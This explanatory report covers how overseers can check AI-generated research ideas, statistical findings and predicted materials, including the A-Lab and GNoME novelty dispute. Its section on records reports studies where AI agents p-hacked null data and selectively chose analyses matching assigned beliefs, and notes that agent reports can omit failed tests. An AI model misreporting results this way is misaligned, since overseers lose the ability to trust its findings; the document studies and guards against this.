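*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI agent had written them. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

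In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table compares the ideas' average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried them out.

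| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more on each one and ended up lower. The final difference between the two groups is less certain, as it was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. This is safer than counting each review separately because reviews of the same project are not independent.

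Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores was moderately negative, so picking the ideas that most excited reviewers would have been a poor strategy.

Changes to the ideas during the experiments explain little of the drop. Six AI ideas originally included human evaluation but ended up with automatic evaluation, and excluding them did not alter the conclusions. Si and colleagues put more weight on the information available to reviewers. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Afterwards they had the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

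Selection may also have contributed to the drop. The AI agent had picked its ideas from thousands by how good they looked on paper, and ideas picked this way should turn out worse than they looked, for the same reason that top-scoring candidates do. The human ideas had not been selected this way. The study covered only prompting techniques, and the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems.

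### Predicting results before running the experiment

More recently, researchers have checked AI models' judgments directly against results. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that writes machine-learning programs, each of which can take hours to run. They took 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches and asked AI models which program in each pair had led to the better result, a question that random guessing would get right half the time.

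| Method of choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One model (three tried) | 65% to 67% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68% |
| A model that reads the reasoning of all three | 69% |
| A model that can run pilot experiments for 5 minutes | 79% |
| The same, for 30 minutes | 83% |
| The same, for 4 hours | 84% |

Adding judges to the panel helped very little, presumably because the models tend to be wrong about the same programs. Five minutes of small experiments helped much more. The models also chose better when they could see the scores of earlier programs. These percentages would probably be lower for pairs with nearly equal results, which the researchers had removed.

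Foster and colleagues then used the method in live searches on 20 tasks. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and ran one. When that program was chosen at random, the agent reached an average score of 0.684 after 24 hours. With a model choosing, it reached 0.711, and with five-minute pilots it reached 0.729. Running all 15 and keeping the best, without counting the extra computing time, gave 0.748. The pilots therefore captured about 70% of the possible gain over random choice, even though their running time counted against the 24 hours. The improvement was barely statistically significant.

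A ranking with numbers is more useful, because the cost rule depends on how much better one candidate is than another. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict how much each of 269 ideas would change a program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the real results shared about half their variation, and it predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas. The worst, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and predicted the direction correctly for 69%.

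Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, the average gain from a model's top-ranked idea is the best idea's gain multiplied by the square root of R². That is 70% of the best idea's gain for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. The Opus 5.5 result is close to the equal-variance case in the earlier table, where the top scorer among 10,000 candidates gains 27 points and the best candidate gains 39.

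Bansal and colleagues say that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the result by two units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But an overseer has only the prediction and must estimate the likely result from it. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of two units, the average improvement is about 1.6, and for Kimi K3 it is about 1.2. These predictions should therefore be adjusted somewhat toward zero, even though they look cautious.

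Accuracy also varied between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's R² ranging from 0.81 on one to 0.02 on another. The average probably overstates accuracy, because the researchers had asked that half of the ideas make the program worse, which should make good and bad ideas easier to tell apart.

Candidates can also be ranked by a model trained on past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners from public leaderboards and trained models to pick the winner. Bansal and colleagues note that models trained on past outcomes have so far been the best at choosing between research ideas. But leaderboards mostly list methods that worked well enough to publish, while most of an AI system's candidates fail, so a laboratory's own record of failed tests would be better training material.

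All of these measurements come from machine learning, where language models were trained on a lot of similar code. The measurements are weak evidence of how well a model can rank molecules.

### Auditing the low-ranked candidates

An overseer can measure how well a ranking works by testing some low-ranked candidates too. The overseer fixes the ranking first, then draws a random sample from the bottom and mixes it with the high-ranked candidates so that the technicians don't know which are which. If the ranking works, the high-ranked candidates will succeed more often.

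In the running example, the laboratory could check the filter by spending 25 of its 200 tests, or $50,000, on molecules that the filter rejected. The other 175 tests would include about 24 real molecules instead of 28. If the filter were useless, the rejected molecules would succeed as often as the ones it passed, which is about 12.5% of the time after allowing for the real ones that the assay misses. All 25 would then fail only about 4% of the time, so 25 failures would be good evidence that the filter works. The laboratory should count only hits that survive confirmation, because the assay will wrongly pass about one of the 25.

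The same result is much weaker evidence of how many real molecules the filter missed. Twenty-five failures in 25 tests are compatible with a success rate of up to 11%, which would mean more than 1,000 real molecules among the 9,425 rejected. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 random tests without a success, so the overseer should combine the audit results from every round.

Checking a finer ranking takes more tests. Suppose a tournament sorts the 575 molecules that passed the filter, and 20% of the top half are real but only 8% of the bottom half. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the laboratory would need to test about 130 molecules from each half, which exceeds its budget of 200 tests. It would have to combine results from several rounds before it knew whether the tournament was worth running. Until then, it can test 200 of the 575 at random and expect about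 28 of them to be real.

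## Testing many candidates without counting chance successes

If the laboratory tests 200 of the 575 filtered molecules, about 28 of those tested will be real ones. The assay detects about 25 of these and wrongly passes about 9 of the other 172. The laboratory gets about 34 hits and can't tell from the first test which 9 or so are false.

### How many hits are real

The precision of a test depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* (the share of real candidates that pass) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of unreal candidates that pass anyway):

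precision = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of tested candidates that are real and pass, and the denominator adds the share that are not real but pass. For the filtered molecules, *b* is 13.9%, *d* is 90% and *f* is 5%, so the precision is 74%. If the laboratory had drawn its 200 molecules from all 10,000, *b* would have been 1%, and the same assay would have produced about 2 true hits and 10 false ones, a precision of 15%.

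A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by *d* ÷ *f*, which is 18 for this assay. The filtered molecules start at 80 to 495, so a pass raises their odds to 1,440 to 495, or about 3 to 1. A molecule from the full set starts at 1 to 99, so a pass raises its odds only to 18 to 99. To reach 90% precision on the full set in a single test, the assay would have to pass no more than about one in 1,000 unreal molecules.

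### Repeating the hits

A second test adds little work because it covers only the hits. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, passing it multiplies the odds that a hit is real by 18 again.

| | Filtered molecules | Drawn from all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 200 | 200 |
| True hits | 25 | 1.8 |
| False hits | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| Precision after one test | 74% | 15% |
| Cost of repeating the hits | $67,000 | $23,000 |
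| Real molecules that pass twice | 22.5 | 1.6 |
| Precision after two tests | 98% | 77% |
| Total cost per confirmed real molecule | $21,000 | $261,000 |

The unfiltered route needs a third test to reach 98%, which raises its cost to about $293,000 per confirmed molecule. The laboratory's $400,000 doesn't cover the repeats on either route. If the laboratory can't find more money, it should run about 171 first tests on filtered molecules and keep the other 29 tests for repeats, which would yield about 19 confirmed real molecules.

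These figures collapse if the repeat shares the first test's errors. Suppose all the false hits are molecules that fluoresce on their own, and the second test also reads fluorescence. Every false hit passes again, while the second test misses two or three real ones. Precision drops slightly, to 72%, and the laboratory has spent $67,000 for nothing. If half the false hits have a cause of this kind, precision rises only to 83%. The repeat should therefore use a different method, not just a fresh sample. (A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory that the next section describes, ran into a shared error between prediction and check.)

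### Limiting the false share of a list

Statisticians can use p-values to limit false hits without knowing the base rate. A candidate's p-value is the probability that a candidate with no effect would give a result at least as strong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted candidates that have no effect, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps it below a chosen target.

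With ten candidates and a target of 5%, the overseer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank times 5%, divided by ten.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No |
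| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.050 | No |

The overseer then finds the lowest row marked "Yes", here rank 4, and accepts every candidate down to and including that row. This includes the third candidate, even though it missed its own limit. The usual cutoff of 0.05 would have accepted six candidates.

If none of the ten had any effect, about 0.2 of them would have p-values of 0.020 or less. Four candidates met that cutoff, and 0.2 is 5% of four. In the running example, 200 useless molecules would produce about 10 hits at a 5% false-positive rate. That is about 30% of the 34 hits, close to the true figure of 26%.

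The procedure requires valid p-values and a complete list of tests. An AI system's report can easily leave out failed candidates, which makes the list incomplete. Among 1,000 useless candidates, about one will match the best p-value in the table by luck. If the overseer sees only ten of the 1,000, the limits will be a hundred times too high.

The guarantee is also an average over many lists, and it needs the tests to be independent or related in certain benign ways. Near-duplicates among AI-generated candidates can break that condition. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by a standard measure of diversity. Taking the ten from ten different models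 raised that only to 3.6. Candidates this similar may all give false positives in the same assay. A 5% false discovery rate could then mean that one list in twenty is entirely false and the rest have no errors, and an overseer with only one list can't tell which kind it is.

### Candidates that keep arriving

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can accept any result, so it doesn't suit an AI system that proposes and tests hypotheses all year. Javanmard and Montanari's *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) addresses this problem with a method called LORD, which starts with a small error budget, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery.

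Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives an example of LORD with a target false discovery rate of 5%. The first hypothesis has a p-value of 0.00009, below the threshold of 0.00027, so it counts as a discovery and the next threshold rises to 0.00247. The second has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass the usual cutoff of 0.05 but fails here, and the threshold falls to 0.00057. The threshold keeps falling if later hypotheses also fail. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was 41% with a fixed cutoff of 0.05 and about 1% with LORD. Because 1% is so far below the target, LORD probably also missed some real effects.

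Sargsyan had a computer check a proof of the guarantee, which made its conditions explicit. The p-values must be valid, each threshold may depend only on earlier results, the tests must stay within the budget, and the p-value of a useless hypothesis must be independent of past decisions. AI systems are most likely to break the last condition. If a model is given the result of its first hypothesis and then generates a second one for the same data, the second p-value can depend on the first result. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) shows that the method tolerates some positive dependence between neighbouring tests, but this feedback can create dependence across the whole sequence.

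Sargsyan proposes setting aside a separate portion of the data for each hypothesis before testing begins. This works, but it uses up data quickly. If 2,000 hypotheses share 10,000 patient records, each hypothesis can be tested on only five records.

### Turning model scores into a list

Often the overseer must choose which untested candidates to accept, or send to an expensive trial, using only a model's scores. Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), is a method for choosing them that works with any prediction model. It needs a calibration set, meaning candidates with known outcomes that were not used to train the model.

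For each new candidate, the overseer counts the calibration candidates that failed in the laboratory but scored at least as high. The overseer adds one to that count and divides by one more than the size of the whole calibration set to get a p-value. If 4 of 999 calibration molecules failed but scored at least as high as a new molecule, the new molecule's p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.005. The overseer then runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on these p-values.

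Conformal selection can't improve a poor score. The filter in the running example gives only a pass or a fail, and 86% of the molecules that pass are not real, so at a 10% target the method would correctly return an empty list. A small calibration set also limits the method. With 999 calibration molecules, the lowest possible p-value in this simple version is 0.001, so at a 10% target it must select either none or at least 100 of 10,000 molecules, however good the model is.

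The guarantee assumes that the calibration candidates and the new ones are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and split them at random. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested a case where they aren't. Their model predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat compared with water, and the new molecules had core structures absent from its training data. The target false discovery rate was 20%, but calibrating on molecules with familiar structures gave a rate of about 30%. Calibrating the same model on molecules with unfamiliar structures gave a rate consistent with the target.

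They also tried a common precaution, discarding the 20% of molecules with the most uncertain predictions before picking the top scorers, but this lowered precision from 61.5% to 59.1%. They think the benefit of conformal selection is in deciding how long the list should be, and that it doesn't rank candidates better either.

An AI generator makes the exchangeability problem worse because it is supposed to produce molecules unlike the known ones, and optimising them against the model's score makes it worse still. The base rate is also likely to differ. Half the molecules in a calibration set drawn from published data may be successes, compared with 1% of the new candidates. That difference alone would roughly double the false discovery rate, from a 10% target to almost 20%. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) studies how far the error bound moves in such cases. The safest calibration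 set is a random sample of the new candidates, tested in the laboratory, though testing costs money and the assay's errors get into the calibration. Extensions of the method deal with noisy laboratory labels and, in Hao, Liao and colleagues' *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025), with candidates that must meet several requirements at once, such as being potent and safe.

### Why more candidates do not rescue a weak verifier

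If a laboratory responds to a disappointing list by generating more candidates and testing until enough pass, it will get more hits, but their precision won't improve, and it will fall if the extra candidates are worse. If the system produced 100,000 molecules of which only 100 were real, fewer than 2% of the hits in a random sample would be real.

Some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the tests in HumanEval, a standard collection of coding problems, and ran them through a much more thorough set. Many failed. These false passes limited the accuracy a model could reach with any number of attempts, and for some weak models the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on its first try. Passes that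 took many attempts were also more likely to be false, because they tended to be on harder problems. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If a system makes *N* attempts and submits one of those that pass, chosen at random, then:

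chance that the submission is correct = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *s* is the share of all attempts that pass. With the running example's assay and a 1% base rate, the chance is about 7% after ten attempts and 15.3% after 100. It cannot exceed 15.4%, the precision of the test.

Iyengar also found that a fixed test misses a larger share of wrong programs as the generator improves. On the HumanEval problems, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. But an overseer who measured a test's false-positive rate on last year's system can't assume that the rate still holds for a new one.

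Adding AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, at least six of them accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing a single judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and barely changed the final success rate. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine judgments raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. The models in these tests are old, so the percentages will differ today, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that makes mistakes.

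### The record an overseer should demand

All of these methods depend on knowing how many candidates and tests produced a result, and a finished report rarely includes this. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four current AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test should find a significant result 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

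Reading the report more carefully is not enough either. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents fit 100 statistical models each and report one, at a cost of about $1.68 per analysis. They gave the agents opposing beliefs, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, but told none of them to aim for a particular result. The reports tended to agree with the assigned beliefs, even on data shuffled to remove any real connection. Of 160 reports, 86% passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of a three-person expert panel approved 31 of the 40 reports it checked. Reviewers could see how selectively an agent had chosen its model only from the log of the other 99.

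The record should begin with the number of candidates the system generated, including those it discarded, and list every test and analysis run on them. A useless candidate that goes through 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

If the log is missing, an overseer can sometimes reconstruct how the agent chose its analysis by running it again. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent, replay it on many subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If the agent chooses that analysis twice as often when the result looks favourable as it does overall, the reported p-value should be doubled, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In their simulations, this brought the error rate close to 5%. The correction requires many runs and assumes that nobody revised the instructions after seeing early results.

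The record should also contain predictions and an analysis plan, both filed before testing. Such preregistration works when the data do not exist yet. It works less well when AI analyzes existing data, because a researcher can run the model, look at the answer, revise the analysis and only then register it, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out. The paper proposes committing to an analysis that a later model will run.

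Withheld data are harder to get around. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* suggests copying machine-learning competitions, which publish one dataset for exploration and keep another private for confirmation. The private data have to be stored where the agent can't open them, since it may use any file it can open. Sargsyan built a sandbox that doesn't contain the confirmation data while the AI's code is running, but this can't help if the data are public and the model has already learned them. A laboratory can get the same protection by having the system record its predictions before the assay begins.

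Withheld data also become a less reliable test with reuse. Each time the system receives results for its candidates, it can tailor the next ones to the same data. The overseer should therefore use each portion for one decision and then treat it as exploration data.

### Automated falsification

An AI system can also test hypotheses under rules that limit its errors. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that takes a hypothesis in plain language and tries to refute its consequences one at a time. One agent proposes a consequence and a test of it, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data tables. A second model checks whether the test is relevant. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.

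POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which works like the payout on a bet. If the hypothesis is false, each dollar staked returns a dollar or less on average, however the agent chooses its bets. The chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is then at most 10%. POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches ten, so it can stop testing at any point without inflating the error rate.

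One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test found no evidence for it (a p-value of 1), which cut the stake to 0.5. The second, on whether ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as related genes, gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the stake to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare variants of the gene, gave a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the stake to about 31, above the threshold of ten.

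In tests on three sets of hypotheses, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of the hypotheses made false by shuffling the data, in line with its 10% limit, and detected 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, its error rate on the two biology sets rose to 30% and 34%. The choice of model had an even larger effect, with POPPER wrongly accepting 78% of the false hypotheses in one set when it used Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024. Nine biologists and statisticians who attempted the same kind of task had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long. Current models are much better at writing code, but *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that AI agents can still make subtle errors on well-defined statistical tests.

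POPPER's 10% limit applies to each hypothesis separately, which seriously restricts its use on large candidate sets. If 100 of 10,000 hypotheses were true, it would accept about 60 true ones and up to 990 false ones, so its precision could be as low as about 6%. Its developers list control of the false discovery rate as future work. For now, an overseer could use POPPER to filter candidates before laboratory testing, much like the filter in the running example.

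### A central register of AI-generated hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to enter each hypothesis in a central, machine-readable register before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. Preregistration has spread slowly outside clinical trials, partly because it makes extra work for researchers, but an automated system could do it with one more software call. The register would also preserve failures, which journals seldom publish and which developers could use to train models on what doesn't work. Bisht and colleagues concede that agreement and compliance would be difficult to get.

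Under the proposal, overseers would learn how many candidates there were, which they usually don't know now, but only if the rules also require registrants to report outcomes. Otherwise, someone could register 10,000 hypotheses and later point to the three that came true without showing the other 9,997. Even with that rule, a company could run its tests privately and register only the winners. For important claims, the overseer should therefore ask for a fresh test on data or samples that nobody had when the hypothesis was registered.

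## Confirming a new material: crystal predictions and the A-Lab

The fresh test for a candidate crystal is to make it. The overseer must then decide whether the sample contains the predicted compound and whether anyone had made that compound before. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, reported dozens of new materials after 17 days of work. Other chemists soon argued that none of the materials was new, and in 2026 the team corrected its paper.

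### What "stable" meant in GNoME's predictions

GNoME is a family of Google DeepMind models that predict a crystal's energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used the models to filter more than a billion variations on known crystals. They then calculated the energies of the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a slower method that approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons, and used the results to train the models for the next round. After six rounds, DFT calculations supported more than 80% of the models' picks. Nobody had made these crystals at this stage, so a GNoME entry is a reasoned prediction on the scale of four evidence levels.

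A compound is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose the compounds A₂B and AB₂ each have an energy of −100 units per atom. An equal mixture of the two has the same composition as AB, so AB is stable only if its energy is below −100. At −90 it would tend to break up into the other two. Chemists call the set of lowest available energies the convex hull.

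Whether a compound is on the hull depends on which other compounds the database contains. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases, but only about 381,000 remained on the new hull once they were also compared with each other. Later discoveries could displace these too, as GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 that earlier databases had listed as stable. The calculated energies also contain errors. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the calculation with a more accurate version of DFT, about one in six of the new two- and three-element crystals no longer looked stable.

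The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't give a recipe for making the compound or show that it is useful. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applied a model that predicts which crystals chemists can make to 554,054 GNoME structures on or very near the hull, and only 92,310 (17%) passed.

DFT also gives every atom a fixed position. In many real crystals, two elements share the same set of positions more or less at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. Chemists call this disorder, and furnace heat favours it. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) found some form of disorder in 47% of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the largest catalogue of measured inorganic crystals. A chemist who tries to make a predicted ordered crystal may therefore produce a disordered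 one that chemists have known for decades.

### How the A-Lab made and identified its samples

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The paper now has a corrected text and a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The work went through five steps.

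1. The team took compounds that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, labels "theoretical". It kept those on or near the hull, cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data, and removed any that appeared in two collections of published work or would react with air.
2. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target, and a temperature.
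3. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
4. An X-ray machine scanned the powder for eight minutes, and a neural network worked out which compounds it contained and in what proportions.
5. If the target made up more than half of the product, the lab counted a success. If not, another algorithm used the failed reactions to choose a new recipe.

The lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. The team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%, according to Chemistry World. Attempting targets at the same rate, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals.

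Confirming a new material depended on the fourth step, X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and come out strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a compound, chemists adjust a model crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

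Different crystals can give nearly the same diffraction pattern, and a mixture of known compounds can look like one new compound, so a good fit does not prove that the model is right. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the predicted structures. The check therefore shared the prediction's assumption that each element had its own sites in the crystal, which made agreement between the two weaker evidence than it seemed.

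### Four kinds of error

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products one by one. The group, led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, found four kinds of error among the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
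|---|---|
| The model fitted the measured pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version existed | 24 |
| The team identified the compound correctly, but it was already known | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 reported successes. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, even counting seven partial successes.

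One example is Mg₃NiO₄, a predicted oxide in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate places. The ordered crystal should produce an extra X-ray diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's sample lacked it. The sample was almost certainly an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so replacing a quarter of the magnesium with nickel at random should give about 4.203, which matches the A-Lab's sample.

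Sometimes a diffraction pattern cannot show whether a compound is new. Five of the A-Lab's compounds contained lead and antimony, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For the one that also contained tin, the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered versions are almost identical. The known disordered version, with some leftover tin oxide, explained the data well enough. Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases a chemist should assume the compound is the known one until evidence rules that out.

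Their own fits are limited because they didn't have the original readings and reconstructed them from the published graphs. They do not claim that the fits are definitive. This limitation matters little for Mg₃NiO₄, where a whole peak is missing, but more where the argument depends on small differences in peak height.

### What the 2026 correction settles

Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that the correction appeared in January 2026. In it, Szymanski and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. After refitting the patterns by hand, they upheld 36 of the remaining 40 successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, and the official count is now 36 of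 57 targets, or 63%.

This settles the dispute over novelty, mainly because the team gave up the claim. In the corrected paper, the team acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. But it doesn't state how many of the 36 were new to science, so the correction offers no alternative to Leeman and colleagues' count of zero.

The dispute over identification is only partly settled. The team reports that in all 36 cases the X-ray pattern fits well only if the target is included. But it counts a partly disordered version of the target as the target, while Leeman and colleagues regard that version as a different compound, often a known one. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same powder confirms the prediction. The new analysis also reused the old X-ray data, so it could not distinguish versions whose patterns are nearly the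 same.

The A-Lab's results are better evidence that it can devise working recipes than that it found new materials. A platform that makes a compound without having seen a recipe for it has done something useful, even if a chemist had already made that compound. Leeman and colleagues were also impressed by the robotics and the recipe planning. An overseer could credit the A-Lab with 36 syntheses by the team's definition, but with no discoveries until someone shows which products are new.

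### How much of GNoME's list is new

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, asked whether chemists could make the compounds GNoME predicted, whether those compounds were more than trivial extensions of known ones, and whether they had any use.

To test novelty, they drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the published list of stable structures and traced all ten to structures already in the ICSD. One was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are so chemically similar that they will almost certainly share places in the crystal, and niobium probably joins them. That would make the compound a variant of a zirconium, iridium and nitrogen compound that chemists described in 1967. The result is strong evidence that most of the list has such precedents, but with a sample this small, up to 31% of the entries, or about 119,000, could still have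 none.

Some entries also fail on credibility. TbSmF₃₀ contains so much fluorine that part of it sits in the crystal as separate fluorine molecules, a structure not seen in any known fluoride. Usefulness is doubtful for nearly 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, because they contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium's longest-lived isotope. Cheetham and Seshadri still found the overall compositions credible and expected some of the entries to be new. They would call the entries "proposed compounds" and keep the word "material" for a compound that does something useful.

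Google DeepMind replied, "We stand by all claims", in a statement to 404 Media for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. The company said that it had deliberately placed different elements in known structures and that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. The statement referred to "candidate materials", which is easier to defend than the company's original headline, "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning".

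Merchant and colleagues matched 736 of their structures to crystals that experimenters had made independently, so the method can find compounds that exist. But those matches are 0.2% of the structures listed as stable, and nobody has recorded how many attempts to make the others have failed. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the predictions is right.

Jakob and colleagues later estimated how much of the list would turn out disordered. They trained a model on measured crystals to predict from the formula alone whether two elements would share a position in the crystal, and it was right for 90% of the crystals held back for testing. The model predicted disorder in 80% to 84% of the 554,054 GNoME structures, depending on how cautious a threshold they used. The cautious threshold wrongly flagged just under 5% of ordered crystals in the test, so false alarms would hardly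 change the estimate if that rate held. It may not hold, because GNoME's formulas are unlike the ones the model learned from, and they warn of significant uncertainty. The model also flagged only 16 of 23 A-Lab products with known disordered versions.

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Its automated search matched 0.73% of sampled GNoME structures to a known disordered crystal. That is a lower bound, since the search can find only relatives already in the databases, and manual inspection found many more. The true share could be well below 80%, but an overseer should still assume that a GNoME entry will probably turn out to be disordered until there is evidence against it.

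### A stricter count, made by hand

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strictest recent tests, done without a robot. The researchers chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, then kept some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

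Eight targets formed an ordered crystal with the right formula. Eleven formed disordered crystals or similar mixtures, 11 separated into several compounds, and four gave patterns that the team could not interpret. Three of the eight ordered crystals were already known, and three were new by any standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The other two were borderline. A 1974 paper had listed the formula of one without a structure, and the structure of the other was already known for a different mix of the same elements.

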